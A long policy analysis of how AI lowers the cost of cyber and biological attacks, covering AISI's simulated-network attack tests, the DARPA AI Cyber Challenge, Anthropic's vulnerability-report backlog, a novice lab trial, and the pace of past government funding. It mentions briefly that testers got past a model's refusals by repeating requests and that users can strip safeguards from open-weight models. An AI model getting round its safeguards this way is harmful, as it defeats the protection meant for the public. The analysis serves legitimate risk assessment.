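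In 2025, Epoch AI measured how fast the price per token, the small piece of text by which AI companies charge, fell for models that reach a given score on a test. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50. MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing, measured the cost of running a whole test at a given level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that this cost fell more slowly, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

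Much of the difference can come from the number of tokens used. Many newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and an AI agent may read and write millions of tokens to finish one job. If the price per token falls by a factor of 50 but the cheaper model needs ten times as many tokens, the cost of the task falls only by a factor of five. The two groups also used different tests and periods. Epoch AI's fastest declines began after January 2024, and nobody knows how long such rates can last.

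Consider an attack that needs $10,000 of computing today. If the cost of the whole task falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it is:

$$C(t) = \frac{\$10{,}000}{r^{t}}$$

| Time from now | 5 times a year | 10 times a year | 50 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $5,850 | $4,640 | $2,710 |
| 1 year | $2,000 | $1,000 | $200 |
| 2 years | $400 | $100 | $4 |

An attacker with $10,000 could afford one attempt today and 5, 10 or 50 attempts after a year. Repeated attempts are valuable in a cyberattack because one success may be enough. The last column probably overstates the fall in cost, because it applies a decline in token prices to the cost of a whole task.

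In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. That is a 2.5-fold drop in four months, or about 15-fold a year if it continued. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, a 45-fold drop in five months. Extending that rate to a full year gives a drop of about 9,000-fold, which is not a credible forecast. These are list prices from different companies, so the differences reflect pricing decisions as well as technical progress.

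The same tests also show that token prices alone are a poor guide to what an attack would cost. For a fixed 100 million tokens, DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 71 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.5, but it was only 45 times cheaper per solved task, presumably because it used more tokens. GLM-5.2's saving was larger per task than per token.

### What lags and prices leave out

The usual lag applies only if developers decide when a model's weights become public. Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets its full capabilities immediately, with no lag, and comparisons of published models would not show this.

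Epoch AI notes that leading companies do not always release their best models, so the true lag between closed and open models may be longer than the measured one. Defenders benefit from that extra time only if a company warns them about its unreleased model or lets them use it.

A model's release date is an imperfect measure of when its capabilities become available, because safeguards can restrict their use. A company may sell a closed model to anyone from the first day, but it can still monitor customers, refuse requests and close accounts. Once a model's weights are public, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the copies. Some safeguards are weak even before anyone removes them. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American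 models in its comparison.

A developer can lengthen the buffer by holding back a model's weights after the model goes on sale. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work. A delay helps less if the safeguards are easy to remove, but it still gives defenders time.

Most people don't have the hardware to run the largest open models. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends using at least 64 specialized AI chips to run it. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score on a general index in Mozilla's report, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. The overall gap between open and closed models was only 3 points.

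An attacker can rent computing power instead of buying it, though the provider may notice how it is used. Capable models take longer to reach home computers, where people can use them privately. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched earlier frontier models within a year. That lag is much longer than four months but shorter than the couple of years Toner allows.

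General indexes also provide little information about specialized biological tools, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Researchers have published many such tools openly from the start, so there may be no leading closed model from which to measure a lag. Biologists are using chatbots alongside these tools more than in place of them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialized AI tools. Measuring the lag for chatbots alone could therefore miss a danger that comes from combining the two.

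Practical skill is the hardest part to infer from a score. A model may answer written questions about growing a virus as well as an expert, but a novice following those answers may still contaminate the sample. Only laboratory trials with novices can show how much the answers help. Cyber scores have a similar weakness because AISI's simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

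## Trials of AI in attack and defense

AI has made software flaws much cheaper to find, but people still repair them slowly. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws that its models found in open-source software, and developers had repaired 629 of them. In a 2025 biology trial, researchers found little sign that AI helped 153 novices finish difficult laboratory work, though the models used are now more than a year old.

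### Planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge

The most controlled evidence on cyber defense comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held from 2023 to 2025. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025, each with a system it had built to find and repair software flaws without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models while its system ran for about 143 hours.

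The organizers took real open-source programs, including one for inspecting network traffic and one for reading PDF files, and planted 63 flaws in them. *SoK*, a study of the competition by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), explains that most of these flaws were handmade and resembled old ones. An exact copy of an old flaw would have been a poor test because an AI model might have seen the repair in its training data. The systems had to check a recent change to a program in 32 of the 48 scored tasks and search all of a program's code in the other 16. A system proved that a flaw existed by supplying an input that made the program misbehave. A working repair earned three times as many points as a proof because it saves developers more work.

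Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the shares were 37% and 25%. DARPA originally counted 70 planted flaws in the final, so older accounts give lower percentages. A flaw counts as found if any of the seven systems found it, and no single system matched the combined figures.

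DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but a "task" here is much less than a repaired flaw. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines it as one successful submission, which could be a proof, a repair, a verdict on somebody else's warning, or a bundle that links these together. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models in total. Dividing that by the repaired flaws gives a much higher figure:

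$$\frac{\$359{,}000}{43\text{ repaired flaws}} \approx \$8{,}300\text{ per flaw}$$

This figure overstates the cost of one efficient system, because several teams often worked on the same flaw. But it leaves out two years of engineers' work and the $8.5 million that DARPA awarded to the top three teams.

Repairs also have to be right, which automatic tests can't guarantee. Zhang and colleagues had experts review the repairs and found that 16% to 21% were wrong even for systems with high accuracy. They also gave the planted flaws to two simpler AI agents. Of the repairs that passed every automatic test, 38% were wrong for one agent and 46% for the other. Some stopped a crash without removing its cause, and one made an image program produce the wrong colors along edges. The AI models cost $120 for one agent and $222 for the other, far less than normal pay for the week of expert work needed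 to check each agent's repairs.

The contest results may also overstate the systems' abilities, since Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fuzzers could detect 34 of the 63 flaws without AI. But several systems lost points for reasons unrelated to their skill with code. For example, one program needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably crashed two of the leading systems. Better engineering could therefore raise the scores without any progress in AI.

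The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 repairs, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 repairs. DARPA then offered the finalists $1.4 million to use their systems on important open-source software and work with its developers. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If DARPA paid out the whole sum, it spent about $17,000 per flaw found, roughly twice what the teams spent on computing and AI models per flaw repaired in the final. Prize money is a rough measure of cost, but it at least covers some of the work of dealing with other people's software.

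### Attacks on networks without defenders

AISI uses simulated networks to test how well AI models can carry out a long attack. One, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to capture completely, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

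A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version completed the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10.

Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three completions are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%, and six completions with a rate between about 26% and 88%. The rise from three to six could therefore be luck, although the first completions of the industrial system are better evidence of progress.

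AISI confirms that the networks had no active defenders and no defensive software, and that the model paid no penalty for actions that would have set off alerts. It also gave the model access to the network at the start. These conditions matter a lot for an attacker who can afford to keep trying. If each attempt has a 30% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five works is:

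$$1 - 0.7^{5} \approx 83\%$$

On a monitored network, the first failed attempt might alert the staff, who could then block the other four. AISI therefore concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks, and says it can't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The Decoder reports that AISI is building harder tests with active defenses.

The simulated network is much more like the water utility whose only security specialist does the job in his spare time than like a bank with a security team. An attacker can also get better results by paying for more computing, since the model was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per run. The utility can't respond the same way, because it mainly needs somebody to install updates and watch for alerts.

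### Real flaws and the people who repair them

Since spring 2026, Anthropic has used Mythos Preview and other models to search open-source programs for flaws, which it reports privately to the developers who maintain each program. It publishes running totals (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Number of flaws, 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
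| Flaws that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers repaired | 629 |
| Repairs that users installed | no count |

The confirmed flaws and the reported flaws are largely different groups. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers, and it warns that these may include false alarms. The other 1,862 went through the outside firms first. If the two groups don't overlap, more than 4,000 confirmed flaws had not yet reached maintainers.

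The totals for 22 May, recorded on a security mailing list (Openwall, 2026), can be used to compare the pace of reporting and repair over the following 164 days.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +21 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 | +3.2 |
| Reported but not repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 | +18 |

The share of flaws that maintainers had repaired doubled, from 6% to 12%, while the backlog tripled. At 3.2 repairs a day, clearing the backlog would take them almost four years even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. However, some of the reports will need no repair, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

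Repairs have nevertheless sped up. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes a study by the security company Tuskira of the program's first nine weeks. During that time, Anthropic reported about 25 flaws a day and maintainers repaired 1.5 a day, or more than 16 reports for every repair. Since then, there have been fewer than seven reports for every repair.

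The record can look much worse with a different denominator. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck calculated that maintainers had fixed only 0.8% of the flaws. It divided the repairs by all the flaws the models had found, including those Anthropic had not yet reported to anyone. That percentage is useful for judging the whole process, but it is a poor measure of how maintainers handle the reports they receive.

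Outsiders can't fully check these numbers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier called the data "fishy", objected that Anthropic withheld details, and disputed that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, but it also benefits from publicity about how many its model finds. The low number of repairs is more believable than the claim that the model is superior, because it makes the project look less successful.

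Developers who receive such reports describe the same problem. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project behind the data transfer tool curl, says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that AI reports are easy to generate, hard to process and rarely include a fix. Each takes him and his colleagues hours or days to assess, but once they have confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick. The slow step in a project like curl is therefore expert judgment, and a system that only writes fixes would do little to speed it up.

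OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* says that a little over 400 reports in 12 months led to 43 published vulnerabilities, or about one in ten. The outside firms in Anthropic's project confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed. OpenSSL's rate is probably lower partly because it takes reports from anyone, and a report can describe a real bug that no attacker could use. A public program could save maintainers a lot of time by paying experts to filter reports first.

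Several people often report the same flaw, too. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained in May 2026 that the Linux kernel's private security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because researchers were running the same AI tools and finding the same things. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that Google's program that pays for reports of open-source flaws stopped taking submissions on 1 October 2026, after a surge in invalid ones. Google plans to reconsider in early 2027.

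In July, the US government responded to the flood of reports with Gold Eagle, a program to build a central clearinghouse for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* also lists at least five new industry projects. A clearinghouse could remove duplicates and direct experts to the most dangerous flaws, but it would help much less if it only forwarded more reports to the same few maintainers.

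### From a repair to a protected computer

A security fix doesn't protect a computer until its owner installs it. Maintainers may first fix a program's development version and leave the released version that people use unchanged. An attacker who reads the public fix can then learn how to attack everyone still using the released version. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses research into these missing fixes, which AI has made much easier to find.

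Companies that distribute the software then have to include the fix in their own versions, and a single flaw in a popular image tool can affect 18 or more of these versions. Large organizations usually test an update for two to six weeks before installing it, because a repair can break something else. Tuskira estimates that it takes three to five months to get from the private report to a fix running in a company. The systems in DARPA's final took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair. Since open models trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months on cyber tasks, even a prompt repair could take up most of the time before attackers have similar tools.

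Many organizations don't completely fix security flaws, even ones that attackers are already using. In 2025, organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon figures in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The median time for a complete fix was 43 days.

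On 10 June 2026, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to fix their most dangerous flaws within three days. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sorts flaws by whether the affected system is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is on the list of exploited flaws, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the attacker gains total or partial control. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets the worst condition on all four criteria, and they must also check whether somebody has already broken in. VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* reports that the three-day deadline also applies to some other combinations, including some flaws that attackers are not yet known to have used.

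The order gave agencies 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet these deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the federal program that approves cloud services, required its suppliers to follow matching rules by the same date.

Three days is about a fourteenth of the 43-day median, but the order also lets agencies postpone less urgent work. At one large agency that CISA examined, only 1% of flaws had a three-day deadline, and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade. That makes the deadline look more achievable, though one agency is a small sample. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be common and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

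The rule speeds up only the last step, installing a repair. An agency still has to wait for a maintainer to write the repair. The order doesn't bind hospitals, water utilities or state governments, and it gives no one outside the federal government money or staff to work faster.

Large companies can fix flaws somewhat faster by hiring more people. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Mythos had found. The number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. In the same month, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, and press reports linked them to rushed updates. If those reports are right, organizations are already giving up reliability to update faster, and some of their testing time is worth keeping.

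### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people with little laboratory experience carry out biological laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI.

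Nobody taught the participants the procedures or told them which materials to use. The AI models ran without their usual safety filters, so the results are also relevant to open models whose users have removed the safeguards.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people succeeded, the result is consistent with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

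The researchers later combined the results from all five tasks for a more precise estimate, and found that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of people would complete a task with the internet alone, about 28% would complete it with AI, with plausible values from 15% to 52%. The researchers estimated an 86% probability that AI helped at all. They estimated the effect on the core sequence directly and got 1.32, also with a wide interval, so it would be a mistake to calculate that effect by applying the 1.42 three times.

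AI seemed most useful for growing cells, where 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. People with AI also finished about six days sooner. On four of the tasks, they got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, though few finished. But for a task that involved choosing pieces of DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

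These results are evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models turned novices into capable virologists. They don't rule out a moderate benefit, and they don't measure what current models can do. A newer model might no longer suggest the wrong DNA, and removing that one obstacle could greatly increase the number of people who finish. A newer model would help less with somebody who keeps contaminating samples. More skilled users could also get better results, since the participants had only four hours of training with AI.

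The trial also provides little evidence about attackers with more time or training. Someone who already knows the manual techniques might need help only with the parts the novices could not complete, and a small group could divide the work. Even without AI, five beginners completed the sequence in eight weeks. Models that anyone can download are probably now more capable in general than those in the trial, so repeating the trial with 2026 models would be much more useful for setting budgets than analyzing the 2025 data further.

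### Faster design, slow testing and manufacture

AI can also help people who develop vaccines and drugs. In a 2025 *Nature* study by researchers at Stanford University and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a group of AI agents designed 92 nanobodies, small antibody fragments, against the virus that causes COVID-19. In laboratory tests, two of them bound better to recent variants of the virus. This is a real contribution to design, but laboratory binding is an early test and doesn't show that a nanobody would protect an animal or a patient.

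Design can take only a small part of the time needed to bring a vaccine into use. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the United States did not authorize the vaccine until December, about 11 months later. An AI system that produced the design instantly would have saved only days.

Scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years, however, and already knew which part of the virus to target. For an unfamiliar pathogen, finding a target could take much longer, so AI might save months. It could also save time later by choosing candidates that are less likely to fail in a trial.

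Computers can do much less to speed up tests in people. A volunteer's immune system takes weeks to respond to a vaccine, and some side effects take time to appear. To measure protection directly, researchers also have to wait until enough participants catch the disease. That is impossible for a pathogen that isn't spreading, so developers rely on animal experiments and measurements of immune responses. More money can shorten some delays by paying for more trial sites and letting a company prepare the next stage before the current one ends.

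Physical work also limits how much AI can speed up detection and manufacture. An AI system may spot an unusual genetic sequence in sewage data within minutes, but only after someone has collected the sample and sent it to a laboratory. A manufacturer still has to check each batch of a vaccine, even if AI helped plan its production quickly.

### Where money and AI save time

Money and AI can shorten different steps, and some steps respond to neither.

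| Step | What AI can speed up | What money can speed up | What remains slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Most of the search | More computing | Little |
| Judging and repairing them | Sorting reports, drafting repairs | Paying reviewers and maintainers | Training people who know the program |
| Installing repairs | Choosing urgent updates, running tests | Contractors, spare equipment | Testing on systems that must keep running |
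| Designing countermeasures | Searching for candidates | More laboratory tests | Research on unfamiliar pathogens |
| Testing them in people | Choosing better candidates | More sites, overlapping stages | Immune responses, side effects |
| Making them | Planning production | Factories built or reserved in advance | Construction, quality checks |

A small sum could make a difference to the backlog of software repairs. If each of the 4,458 unrepaired flaws in Anthropic's count needed two days of expert work at $1,000 a day, repairing them all would cost about $9 million, little more than twice what Anthropic has given in cash to open-source security groups. This estimate covers only one company's reports and leaves out the cost of installing the repairs, but even five times that amount would be less than 2% of CISA's budget.

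Paying that bill would not produce the experts immediately. A program may have only a few developers who understand its code well enough to approve a repair, and a newcomer can take months to learn it. Funding maintainers and reviewers before the next surge of reports would therefore provide more protection than spending the same money during one. Vaccine production involves a similar delay on a larger scale. A government that starts building a factory after an outbreak begins may not get any doses from it until the worst is over.

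## Past programs: how fast public money became protection

The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program had paid out about a sixth of its $1 billion nearly three years after Congress created it. Operation Warp Speed, the U.S. COVID-19 vaccine program, went from launch to an authorized vaccine in seven months. Urgency and scale explain part of the difference. Much of the rest depended on what was ready when the money came, such as earlier research, companies that could do the work, and contracts that officials could expand.

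### The build-up after the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators, killing five people and sickening 17 others. Federal funding to counter biological weapons then rose from $1.33 billion in fiscal year 2001 to $4.97 billion in 2002, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense*. Most of the increase came from an emergency spending law that President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, about three months after the first death.

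The new money came too late to help during the attack. Health officials advised about 10,000 people to take antibiotics for 60 days and could draw on a national stockpile that had existed since 1999. Its budget in 2001 was only $51 million.

Spending on purchases and grants grew fastest. The stockpile's budget rose to $645 million in 2002, with another $512 million for smallpox vaccine, and funding for state and local health departments went from $67 million to $940 million. Research spending at the National Institutes of Health took longer to expand, rising from $53 million in 2001 to $198 million in 2002 and $1.6 billion in 2004. An agency can order more of an existing product within weeks, but it has to find scientists and laboratories before it can spend much more on research.

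Smallpox vaccine was the first large result. In November 2001, the health department ordered 155 million doses from Acambis for $428 million. Researchers found that doctors could dilute the old vaccine fivefold and still get the usual response, which stretched the roughly 15 million doses already in storage. In December 2002, 14 months after the anthrax letters, Bush announced that the country had enough vaccine for its whole population. The effort was quick because smallpox vaccine was a very old product and Acambis had been working on a new version under a government contract since 2000.

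Vaccinating people was much harder. The government hoped to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers in 2003 but reached fewer than 40,000, because many workers doubted that an attack was likely and worried about side effects. The vaccine stock would still have been useful in an outbreak.

Funding then leveled off at about $6.5 billion a year, excluding Project BioShield and a one-time sum for the postal service. At a 2008 briefing described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Understanding President Bush’s FY2009 Biodefense Budget Request*, biosecurity researcher Brad Smith said this was probably too little for the long work of developing and testing drugs. Another panelist said hospitals were better prepared than in 2001, although money for state, local and hospital preparedness was by then falling.

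### Project BioShield and the canceled anthrax vaccine

Existing products could not protect against every threat on the government's list, and companies were reluctant to develop new ones for a single buyer that might change its mind. Bush proposed Project BioShield in January 2003 to guarantee them a buyer. The law establishing it took 18 months to pass. Congress set aside about $5.6 billion for ten years and released it in blocks. The last block, $2.175 billion, became available in fiscal year 2009 under the 2004 legislation (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense*, 2008).

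The first large contract failed. In November 2004, the health department promised VaxGen, a small company that had never brought a product to market, $878 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen would receive almost nothing until it delivered. In late 2006, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) blocked a planned trial over doubts that the vaccine would stay potent in storage. VaxGen missed the deadline to start the trial, and the department canceled the contract on 19 December 2006, 25 months after signing it.

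Because the government paid only on delivery, it kept most of the $878 million, but it lost two years. The National Institutes of Health had also budgeted roughly $240 million to move this type of vaccine toward production. The FDA did not license a newer anthrax vaccine, from a different company, until 2023.

By June 2007, the government had signed BioShield contracts worth about $1.05 billion of the $3.39 billion then available, not counting VaxGen. That total included products that had not yet been delivered. The first products to reach the stockpile included an already licensed anthrax vaccine and treatments for radioactive contamination. Botulism antitoxin began arriving in 2007 and an antibody treatment for anthrax in 2009.

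Under Project BioShield, the US government signed a $500 million contract with the Danish company Bavarian Nordic in June 2007 for 20 million doses of a safer smallpox vaccine. Deliveries began about three years later, in 2010, and the FDA licensed the vaccine in 2019. It became the main vaccine against mpox in 2022, but by then millions of the American doses had expired, and clinics ran short.

On the day the VaxGen contract ended, Bush signed the law that created BARDA. Under the new law, BARDA could pay directly for late development, and the government could pay companies part of the price of a BioShield contract as they reached milestones. These changes made it easier for small companies to survive until delivery, but exposed the government to larger losses when a product failed.

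### Operation Warp Speed

The Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. The program began with about $10 billion in emergency funding that Congress had approved that spring, and it had committed about $18 billion by the autumn. It backed six vaccines, two for each of three technologies, so that one technology's failure would not end the effort.

A company usually finishes a small trial, studies the results, raises money for a large trial, and expands its factories only if the large trial succeeds. Warp Speed paid companies to overlap these steps. Moderna and Pfizer both started their large trials on 27 July, with about 30,000 and 44,000 participants, while factories were already making doses or preparing to make them. If a vaccine had failed, its doses would have been worthless. The overlap mainly added financial risk, although the FDA also accepted a shorter safety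 follow-up than usual, with a median of two months.

The contracts divided the risk differently. Moderna received about $950 million for development and a separate $1.5 billion order for 100 million doses. Pfizer took no federal development money but had a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable once the FDA authorized the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020, Moderna's a week later and Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021. It authorized Novavax's in 2022 and never authorized the other two candidates.

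Pfizer might have run its trial at the same pace without a federal purchase order, so the seven months can't be credited entirely to Warp Speed. The program's contribution is clearer for Moderna, a much smaller company that had never sold a product.

Delivery again lagged behind supply. The administration had aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but fewer than 3 million had received a first dose by then. States had received little money to run the campaign until Congress passed another relief law that month.

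Seven months also understates how long a vaccine takes to develop, because it leaves out the earlier coronavirus research, in which scientists learned how to hold the virus's spike protein in a shape that trains the immune system well. In a 2023 *BMJ* study, Hussain Lalani and colleagues counted $337 million of American public money for the research behind mRNA COVID-19 vaccines before the pandemic and $31.6 billion after it began, mostly for buying doses. The earlier money was about 1% of the total, but without it the rest probably could not have bought a vaccine in 2020.

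Several conditions that sped up the response in 2020 may not return. The virus was spreading so widely that Pfizer had 170 cases to analyze within four months of starting its large trial. Volunteers were plentiful, and companies put other work aside. Congress passed its first COVID-19 spending law less than two weeks after the White House asked for money. The response to an attack with an unfamiliar pathogen might have none of these advantages. A new program might also have less existing work to build on, because BARDA wound down its mRNA projects in 2025.

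### Grants for state and local cyber defense

Cyber grants moved much more slowly, even though they needed no scientific breakthrough. Congress created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program in November 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced it ten months later. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the first years in *DHS Implemented a Grant Program*. It found that by 1 August 2024, more than 32 months after the law, about $172 million had gone to 33 states and territories. That was 17% of the planned $1 billion, or 29% of the $600 million for the program's first two years. GAO describes the money as both "provided" and "expended", so some towns may have spent their share later.

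The program's safeguards explain a good part of the delay. Each state had to form a planning committee and write a cybersecurity plan with 16 required parts. It then had to pass at least 80% of the money to local governments, including a share for rural areas, and add its own contribution, which started at 10% and rose each year. These steps directed money to places like the small water utility, but they also required staff that such places lack.

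GAO sampled seven applicants and found that they and the department had followed the law, with permitted exceptions. Five of the seven had not proposed specific projects by the 2023 deadline, so the department held their money until they did. The audit checked compliance and did not measure whether attacks became less successful. The allocation formula guaranteed every state at least 1% of the money regardless of its risk. CISA was required to give Congress a study of risk-based alternatives by September 2024 but had not done so when GAO reported in April 2025.

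The 839 approved projects averaged about $205,000 and were mostly ordinary security work. They included $22 million each for upgrading equipment and monitoring networks, $20 million for finding weaknesses, and $4 million for stronger logins. Only about $250,000 went to projects solely for recovering from an attack, though some projects with more than one purpose may have covered recovery too.

State officials report useful results from cybersecurity grants. Utah's chief information officer told Congress in April 2025 that the state had blocked seven major attacks in six months, according to Government Technology's *States, Locals Call for Renewed, Improved Cyber Grant Program*. Grant-funded tools had stopped one attack on an airport and another on an emergency dispatch center. Tennessee secured nearly 90,000 computers and other devices on local networks, according to MeriTalk's *State Tech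 Officials Urge Congress To Renew Cybersecurity Grants*. Tennessee also reported that its school districts had improved their security by more than 30%, in testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

These officials were asking for more money, and nobody compared their towns with similar ones that had received no grants. But the stopped attacks are concrete examples, and the number of protected devices at least measures what was installed. Connecticut could pay for only half the requests it received in the first year, so a lack of worthwhile projects does not seem to explain the slow spending there.

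Future grants would probably be spent slowly too. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 5078, Protecting Information by Local Leaders for Agency Resilience Act* (2025) estimates from past spending patterns that if Congress provided $250 million a year, payments would rise from $50 million in the first year to $243 million in the fifth. If each year's money follows the same pattern, half of it is spent after about 29 months.

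The program now has no money for new awards. Applications for its last round, worth about $92 million, were due on 15 August 2025 (Ashworth, *DHS Provides $92M for State, Local Cybersecurity Program*, 2025). Its legal authority lapsed that September. Congress revived the authority in November without adding money (StateTech, *Congress Revives State and Local Cyber Grants*, 2025), and in February 2026 extended it to 30 September (House Homeland Security Committee, *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Announces Hearing on State and Local Cybersecurity*, 2026).

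The House has passed a bill to continue the grants through 2033, but it had not advanced in the Senate by September. That month, Quinlan (2026) reported in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities* that state and local groups wanted $300 million for one year. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) lists several other cyber measures that the stopgap bill would extend. State technology leaders were still campaigning for the grants in November, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026).

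States can keep spending earlier awards, since each lasts four years. But the final application deadline passed about eight months before Mythos Preview, whose large jump in cyber ability probably raised the risk to the weakest defenders, whom the program was meant to help.

### Funding times against the diffusion lag

An agency can wait a long time for new money before it starts spending. Agencies normally send their plans to the White House budget office about a year before a fiscal year begins. Suppose an agency identifies a new need in December 2026. If it gets a late addition into the 2028 budget and Congress finishes on time, the money arrives in October 2027, ten months later. If it has to wait for the 2029 budget and Congress is seven months late, as it was with the 2026 homeland security bill, the wait is 29 months.

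Agencies may also be unable to spend an appropriation immediately. Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* notes that the White House budget office must first release the money, and agencies must then award grants and contracts. Another stopgap funding bill would delay new programs further. Patty Murray, who is due to lead Senate appropriations next year, wants such a bill to last until the new Congress takes over, according to Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026).

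| Process | What the time covers | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary budget cycle | New need to appropriation | 10–29 |
| Emergency appropriation | First anthrax death to the January 2002 law | 3 |
| Hiring | The homeland security secretary's estimate for 600 CISA recruits | 12 |
| New grant program | Law to announcement | 10 |
| Cyber grants | Start of the fiscal year to half the money spent | about 29 |
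| Stockpiling a familiar product | Anthrax letters to smallpox vaccine for everyone | 14 |
| New countermeasure, emergency | Warp Speed's launch to first authorization | 7 |
| New countermeasure, ordinary contract | 2007 smallpox vaccine contract to first deliveries | about 36 |
| **Diffusion lag, cyber tasks** | Best closed model to comparable open model | 4–7 |
| **Diffusion lag, all estimates** | Best closed model to comparable open model | 2–8 |

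Some of these times add up. If money takes *m* months to arrive and protection takes another *b* months, while attackers get the capability after a lag of *L* months, defenders are exposed for:

$$E = m + b - L$$

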